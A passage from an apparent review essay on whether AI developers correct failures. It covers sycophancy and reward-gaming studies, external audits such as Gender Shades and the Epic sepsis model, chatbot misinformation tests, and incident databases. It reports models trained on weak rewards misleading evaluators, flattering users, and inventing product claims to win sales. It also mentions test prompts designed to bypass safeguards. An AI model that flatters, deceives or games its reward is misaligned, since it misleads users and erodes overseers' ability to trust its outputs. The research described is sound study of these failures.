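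The programming result depends on a deliberately weak reward. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests. A developer with a large set of tests could use a stronger reward, but it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for an essay or personal advice.

Both 2024 studies used small models in the laboratory. In 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, which millions of people used in ChatGPT. Later research has looked more closely at how real users respond to flattery.

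### Flattery that users prefer

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people on how flattery from AI affects users and how they rate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in a *Science* paper with the same title, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. They also tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, although the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one.

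In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the other half got one that did not. On seven-point scales, the flattered participants rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

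The experiment that Cheng and colleagues added in 2026 tested whether flattery sways people less when they know it comes from a machine. The researchers attributed identical replies to either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received unflattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

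If a company chose between these two chatbots by user ratings, it would pick the flattering one. But the other chatbot told users that they had behaved badly. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism, and a more tactful chatbot might have closed it. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading the advice or finishing the chat. Nobody checked whether they actually came back, or what they thought of the advice after trying to follow it.

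Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, or to make judgements or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

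Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average for some kinds of conversation in which the harm had visibly happened, which is what we would expect if users give lower ratings to failures they can see. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and some may like handing over decisions, so we cannot tell from the ratings how many users were mistaken about their own interests. Even so, a firm that trained its AI to earn more thumbs-ups would be rewarding some conversations that could harm users.

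### Sales, votes and attention

Companies also learn from what people buy and share. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different life stories, who commented on the pitches and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch. In the more successful of their two training methods, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

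They compared each trained model with its original version on new products, politicians and stories. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims. With the more successful method, the results were as follows. (A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.)

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
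|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from a low base, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

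After training, Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 more contests per hundred, but only 0.3 more pitches per hundred contained false claims. Even if each extra false claim had turned a loss into a win, deception would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Unless the checker missed most of the deception, a seller could therefore delete the false pitches and keep nearly all the extra sales, so R in the repair condition (the revenue from the failure) would be small. On social media, Qwen won 7.5 more contests per hundred and made false claims in 3.1 more posts per hundred. Deception could therefore account for up to about 40% of its gain, and removing it might lose the deployer much more revenue.

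The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models again won more contests and more often used misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric. But disinformation in the election messages did not increase on average, and social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

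In a check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the artificial customers predicted people's preferences fairly well. But they are a poor guide to how a market would respond, because nobody in the experiment received a product and so nobody could return the watch case, leave a bad review or sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish invented claims. The companies that supply models can also intervene. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task, but it had no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

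### What people react to and what they want to see

Social media companies have used engagement (such as clicks, replies and time spent) as a training signal for much longer than chatbot companies. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 American Twitter users about the posts in their own feeds. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

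Milli and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that the algorithm's choices expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and that the political posts among them expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political posts less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a bad one for politics. Twitter would have had trouble noticing this from its usage figures, because its own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the site.

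Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty posts for each person by what the person had said about them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can fix one failure and make another worse, although the twenty posts may have included few polite ones from opponents to promote. The study also measured each feed at a single moment, so it doesn't show how people's preferences would change if they used the re-ranked feed for a year.

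A follow-up on the same platform, now called X, suggests that some kinds of engagement mislead more than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted, so the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values the users cared less about. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. A second study by the same team again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

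Replies may be the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but posts they replied to did not, presumably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies are the reason, X could make its feed fit users' values better by lowering that one weight, though it might lose some of the arguments that keep people on the site. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this by changing the weights, and their engagement data come from only 149 people.

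### When a better signal removes the failure

Wen and colleagues tested whether better training signals would prevent these failures. They retrained their models, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate and misled the evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the poor signal had caused most of the harm.

However, the evaluators hardly noticed the improvement. Their approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the more accurate reading model had not learned to give convincing explanations. A company that paid for the better signal would have had a more accurate product, but its customers would have liked it about as much as before. Akerlof's sellers faced the same problem, because buyers will not pay for an improvement they cannot see.

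True answers are often unavailable, but a firm can sometimes wait to see the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that had access to the features of three products when the customer did not. The study scored each conversation by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one was $800 scored 0.8.

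Liang and colleagues used a language model to play the customers. When these customers rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, training made them more satisfied but pushed their average true score below zero. The assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when none did. Liang and colleagues then showed the customers a simulated outcome of each purchase before they rated the assistant. Training now raised both satisfaction and true scores, and the assistant admitted that no option was 8K. It could no longer improve its rating by raising false hopes, because the customer knew how the purchase had turned out. A study with real participants also found that this method left them better off and more satisfied than training on immediate ratings.

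Firms can train on what happens after a sale or conversation instead of on whatever signal is easiest to collect. A shop can count returned goods, a travel site can check whether its customers boarded their flights, and a chatbot company can ask users a month later whether they regret following its advice. But later signals take more time to collect, and fewer people answer, so the firm has to value the information enough to pay for it. A shop that refunds unhappy customers already has a reason to do this, while a company that earns money from the time users spend has less reason to ask whether they regret it. Asking users later also wouldn't reveal some failures, because users never notice them. A customer who doesn't find out that a cheaper television would have been good enough will still give the assistant a good rating a month later.

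## External audits: what firms fixed after outsiders measured a failure

When users never notice a failure, someone else has to look for it. Outsiders sometimes do this through an external audit, testing the firm's system against a stated standard. If they publish the result and name the firm, q in the repair condition (the chance of being noticed and traced) can rise from almost zero to almost one. The firm may still decide that a fix isn't worth the money. To find out what it did, someone has to run the test again, and few auditors have done so.

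### Three named firms and two unnamed ones

The best-known repeated audit concerns programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ each sold such a program to other businesses, which could build it into their own products. Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one widely used collection of test photographs and 86% of another, so a program could do badly on everyone else and still score well overall.

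For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist had the final say on each person's skin type. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through all three programs, which classified gender correctly for between 88% and 94% of the faces. For lighter-skinned men, the error rate was below 1% at every firm. For darker-skinned women, it was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

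Buolamwini and Gebru found much the same pattern when they looked only at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included many people of both skin types. They did this check because the African portraits tended to be less sharp than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

The three firms received the paper on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. On 9 February 2018, the New York Times reported the results and named the firms. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the firms' programs on the same portraits in August 2018 and added two firms that the first audit had neither tested nor named, Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

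| Firm | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Days from private warning to new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 190 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | no warning |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | no warning |

All three named firms released new versions within seven months of the warning, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper story, and the other two firms took about four and a half months. IBM's response was slower than this suggests, because the company had already had the results for seven weeks when the story appeared.

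When IBM repeated the test itself, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, much lower than the 16.97% the auditors found. IBM had counted only the answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence. A customer whose software used every answer would have got an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

The firms did not have to give up accuracy elsewhere. Their error rates across all faces fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and statements from IBM and Microsoft suggest that more varied training photographs accounted for much of the improvement. In terms of the repair condition, the firms gained nothing from the failure (R was about zero), and the fix made the product better for everyone. Even in this easy case, none of the three had closed the gap before outsiders measured it, most likely because they had looked only at overall accuracy, which hid the problem.

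### Whether naming made the difference

In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%, well above those of the three named firms, though neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini took the higher overall rates as evidence that public naming had pushed the named firms to improve.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Both could have performed worse then and improved just as much as the other firms. The comparison also covers only five firms, and the auditors did not pick Amazon and Kairos at random. They chose Amazon after learning that it was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, which had evidently put some pressure on it too.

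Even if the audit caused the improvement, publicly naming the firms may not have been the reason. Within two months, the three firms received a precise description of the fault, a private warning and bad publicity. To isolate the effect of naming, researchers would have to audit a few dozen firms, send every firm its results, and publish the names of a randomly chosen half.

However, IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which makes coincidence less likely. Amazon, the worst of the five firms, had a large gap when the 2019 follow-up first named it. That October, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon's program on a different set of photographs and found a gap of just half a percentage point between the groups it classified best and worst. The new photographs might have been easier, but Clarifai, a company that no earlier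 audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on them.

### The tasks nobody had audited

For this third test, Raji and colleagues used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. The earlier audits had covered only one of the several tasks that commercial face-analysis programs perform. This time, the programs also had to estimate each person's age to within eight years, identify the person, detect whether they were smiling, and find the face in the picture. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the groups each program handled best and worst.

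| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (audited before at Microsoft and Amazon) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's gender gap was still tiny more than a year after it released its new version, so the correction seems to have lasted. But at predicting age, both Microsoft and Amazon did almost 30 points worse on darker-skinned women than on their best group. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that outsiders have publicly tested.

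The age results do not prove this. Estimating age is harder than classifying gender (Microsoft was right 74% of the time on age and 99.9% on gender), and more mistakes leave more room for a gap. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the first audit, so they may once have been larger. Still, if the firms had responded by checking all their products for the same fault, they would easily have found a 29-point gap.

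Programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person had similar problems. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 of them and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. A company could completely fix its gender classifier and still sell a face-matching program with this flaw.

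Some of these tasks may not be worth doing better. Raji and colleagues point out that programs that classify people as male or female can harm transgender people even when they work as designed, and that an audit that rewards accuracy may make such programs seem acceptable. In June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. These withdrawals addressed worries about surveillance that better accuracy could not have removed.

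### A program that measured cost instead of need

People can check a face classifier by looking at the photograph, but it may take years of medical records to see that a program used in health care is failing.

Many American hospitals and insurers give their sickest patients extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or easier access to appointments. They choose these patients using software that scores everyone's future needs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra help, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

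The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year and treated that as a measure of need. It did not use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. A patient who could not get to a specialist cost less, and so looked healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

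Hospitals had missed this. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that compared the predictions with the following year's bills would have concluded that the software worked. Patients who did not get extra help had no way of knowing that a program had ranked them too low. The researchers found the failure because they had both the scores and detailed health records, and because they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

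The developer, which journalists identified as Optum, responded unusually well. It repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

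That would be a repair, since it changes what the software predicts. But the 84% comes from an experimental version tested on the developer's own data, which the researchers and the developer were still turning into a product when the paper appeared. It does not measure what happened to patients at the hospitals that had already bought the software. Some of those buyers also had a reason to prefer the old version, since an organisation trying to cut spending may care more about who will be expensive than about who is ill.

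### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, is one of the main causes of death in hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

A common measure of a sepsis prediction program is how often it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing would give 50%. Epic's fact sheet listed 76% to 83% for its program, but a University of Michigan team found 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the team examined 38,455 hospital stays between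 December 2018 and October 2019. At the alert setting the team tested, the program missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

Much of the disagreement came from what each side counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a doctor had acted, since an alert about a patient who is being treated does not help anyone.

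Hospitals could have run this test themselves, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. Staff could not easily judge the program from everyday use. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection, and the alert would then seem to confirm the doctor's judgement. When the program missed a case, staff either caught it themselves or caught it late, and late diagnosis of sepsis was not unusual. Somebody had to compare thousands of scores with patients' later outcomes to see the pattern.

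A good result at one hospital would not have shown that the program worked at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave scores from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which were probably the hospitals that needed it most.

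Epic released a second version in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan results came out. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a new type of model that learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. These changes address the main criticisms so directly that the outside tests very likely influenced them, though Epic may have had other reasons to rebuild the program.

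Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version scored between 82% and 92%, and the old one between 65% and 84%. The new version did better at every site and alert setting, on every measure they used. Epic's own tests had given 83% to 86%, so this time the company's figures were close to what outsiders found.

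The new version still raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases for their comparison. At that level, among 1,000 patients like those in Michigan, it would catch about 25 of the roughly 41 sepsis cases and raise false alarms for about 160 other patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it would raise only about 40 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The score cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could get far too many alerts or far too few.

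These figures leave out some of the fastest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored the new version's scores during a patient's first hour if a basic blood test was not yet available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study measured how well the program predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients die.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations had not adopted the developer's correction and were still using the old version, over four years after the Michigan test. The new version has to be trained on a hospital's own records, which takes staff and money, and a hospital that has never measured how many cases the old version misses may see no reason to switch.

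### Chatbots and the news

Firms that run chatbots can change their systems overnight, and outsiders have tested those systems repeatedly. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests the leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. According to Euronews (2025), it asks about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request posed as coming from someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

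The results appeared to get worse. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period, as more of them began to search the web.

Whether this was a decline depends on how we count refusals. If we count them as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, because the chatbots debunked 65% of the false claims, up from 51%. If we exclude refusals, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 26% to 35%. The newer chatbots are worse for users who would have gone to a better source after a refusal, but may be better for those who would have believed the rumour anyway.

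The results also vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports failure rates, counting refusals as failures, of 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. This variation comes at least partly from the test, which uses ten different claims each month. If most chatbots repeat one particularly convincing false claim, that alone can raise the average by nearly ten points. A difference between two single months is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

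For the first year, NewsGuard did not say which chatbot got which score. It first did so with the August 2025 results (NewsGuard, 2025). In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The drop from the earlier 35% is consistent with the idea that naming firms makes them act, but it is also well within the range of the monthly swings.

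In tests by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about ordinary news, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and graded the answers for accuracy, sources and context. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares two rounds of answers that the BBC graded. The share with at least one significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in May and June 2025.

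This appears to be a real improvement, since chance is unlikely to explain all of it with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. But the improvement was uneven. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity improved on that measure. Gemini's share fell from 46% to 25%, but almost half its answers still had serious problems with their sources. The BBC used some paid versions in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the progress.

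The second round included 21 other broadcasters, which worked in 14 languages between them. Across all of them, 45% of answers had a significant problem, compared with the BBC's 37%. Only one answer in the BBC's results lacked a direct link to a source, down from 25 in the first round, but the EBU reports that missing links remained a problem for other broadcasters and in other languages. We cannot tell whether the companies fixed the fault where the BBC had complained about it or their products simply work better in English, because the other broadcasters took part only once. The same figures were still in circulation in July 2026, when the EBU called for enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports.

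In the most recent test, from July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them and did better than ordinary search results. But the test was probably easier than NewsGuard's usual one, because NPR left out requests designed to get around safeguards. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbots became more useful for checking rumours, mostly because they stopped refusing to answer. It is much less clear that they became less likely to repeat a falsehood when they do answer.

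NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results, and Microsoft's failed to debunk the false stories more than half the time. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that had gone wrong, those searches stopped producing summaries. That change doesn't affect what the system produces when someone searches for a new false story. Google said it had already updated some of its responses and objected that such questions are rare.

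Outside audits therefore get failures corrected, but mainly the failures the auditors measured, in the places where they measured them, and probably only while the firm expects another audit. The last part is the least certain, because all these auditors returned while the subject was still in the news. If it is right, auditors should keep some questions secret and reuse them in every round alongside new ones. A firm that had only patched the published questions would do no better on the secret ones, and the auditors could tell real improvement from a round with easier questions. Somebody would have to pay for this every few months, including in years when the audits found nothing dramatic.

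## Incident databases: how often a reported failure leads to change

Few auditors have tested the same product twice, and those who did covered only a handful of products. Incident databases cover more, listing thousands of cases in which an AI system allegedly did harm. Four studies have used these databases to find out what happened after the harm became public.

### How a news story becomes an incident

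Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database because companies kept making the same mistakes. He modeled it on aviation's incident records, as he explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). But the database's records come mostly from journalists, while aviation's come from investigators.

Anyone can submit a news story through a web form. An editor checks that it plausibly alleges harm or a near miss involving an AI system, and groups stories about the same event into one incident. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. A few people had submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. A fix made a year later therefore enters the record only if a journalist covers it and somebody submits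 the article.

Two other databases also rely mainly on news reports. Volunteers maintain the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which often describes what happened after an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor that follows news media around the world.

Some harms are hard to record as incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the database's editors discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, or whether it should count as one incident or thousands. The editors have even more trouble with recommendation algorithms, which may harm society without doing anything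 tangible to a particular person. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a newspaper can report.

An entry can also cover one victim or thousands. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because a few entries summarised reports about large numbers of users. A study that reports the percentage of incidents that led to a fix counts each of these entries once, however many people were harmed.

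### What followed 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures. They studied all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries submitted before December 2024. They read a sample of 200 incidents with substantial follow-up and sorted the responses into ten types, then used GPT-4 Turbo to look for each type in the summaries and linked articles of all 1,060 entries.

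| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine, ban, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
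| Discontinued product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

The responsible party made a statement in about half the incidents, counting denials and excuses as well as apologies. AI companies made public statements more than four times as often as they changed a design. Investigations did not always lead to change either. For example, New York's Rikers Island jail kept using a system for analysing violence after the news organisation ProPublica exposed problems with it.

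Three of the rows, design changes, removals and discontinued products, could count as corrections. We can't add them up, because one incident can appear in several rows. But Xiao and colleagues report that 28% of incidents had at least one of these three or a change in law or policy, so somebody reportedly changed, removed or withdrew something in about 20% to 26% of incidents. Many of the removals were probably patches, since taking down one harmful video doesn't stop the system from producing another.

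Using a language model to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues compared its answers with human judgements on 20 incidents for each type of response, ten with the response and ten without. The answers matched 87% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for design changes. Design changes are rare, so even small error rates can greatly alter the count. If the model missed a change in one in ten of the 948 incidents where it identified none, the true number would be about 207, almost double the reported 112. If three in ten of the changes it identified were mistakes, the number would drop to 78. A check on 20 incidents is too small to rule out either possibility, so the true share of incidents with design changes could easily be anywhere from 7% to 20%.

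Some incidents also involved no faulty system to repair. The AIAAIC Repository includes crimes and misuse, such as a man in Massachusetts who used AI tools to make fake nude images of a woman he was stalking. An arrest may be a better response to that than a redesign. Removing such cases would probably raise the share of incidents with a design change.

### Five official responses

Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from a developer or deployer, hoping to learn from the companies what went wrong and how they would prevent it next time. Cybersecurity firms already share information this way.

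It has not worked so far. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for just 48 of the 962 incidents, and most of the tags were wrong. Many of the tagged reports described what victims, schools or politicians had done, and others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist. Only five reports contained an official response that the company had volunteered. (Richards and colleagues give the total number of tagged reports as 163 in one place and 64 in another. The larger number fits their statement that 97% of the tagged reports did not qualify.)

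The five reports included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, Google's statement about Gemini's historical images, and a security company's report on a robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn and improve, but none said what it had learned or what it would do differently. A competitor therefore could not have used the responses to avoid the same failure.

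This is good evidence that companies rarely explain their failures in public, but weak evidence about how often they fix them. In one response that Richards and colleagues discuss, an Epic spokesperson answered criticism of the company's sepsis program by saying that customers could adjust it. Epic later rebuilt the program. A company has little to gain from publishing a detailed account of its own mistake, which may help people who want to sue it and will help its competitors.

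Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. In 45% of all incidents, one organisation had both built and deployed the system, but these made up only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). For example, after students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, parents organised, the police investigated and politicians proposed new laws. None of these responses came from the makers of the software. Because there were so few responses and the tags covered almost any reaction, these percentages are better evidence of public anger than of which companies fix their products.

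### Denials, promises and fixes

The largest of the four studies, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), combines all three databases. A language model read one news article for each of 9,705 entries, usually the first that the database linked to, and listed every action taken in response to the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. The model then sorted the responses in 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types, with up to five types per entry.

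Courts, police or regulators had acted in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Somebody had restricted a system, switched it off or limited its use in 20% to 25%. That range is close to the one from Xiao and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two studies share many incidents and define their categories differently.

Earlier lists of responses to AI risks covered only actions that might reduce harm. Popchanovska and colleagues added denial, which includes rejecting responsibility, refusing to act and keeping quiet about a known harm. They argue that denial can make harm last longer, because it keeps information from the regulators and courts that might otherwise step in. They found denial in only 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries. The true share is almost certainly higher, because journalists can quote an open denial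 but rarely report that a company ignored a complaint.

Popchanovska and colleagues stress that they recorded what the news reported, not whether anyone carried out the response or it worked. A promise to improve a chatbot therefore counts the same as an improvement. The case of CNET, a technology news site, shows how such records can mislead. After readers found errors in articles it had written with AI, CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles. Somebody who read only that month's news would have recorded a withdrawal, but by February CNET was reportedly preparing to start again.

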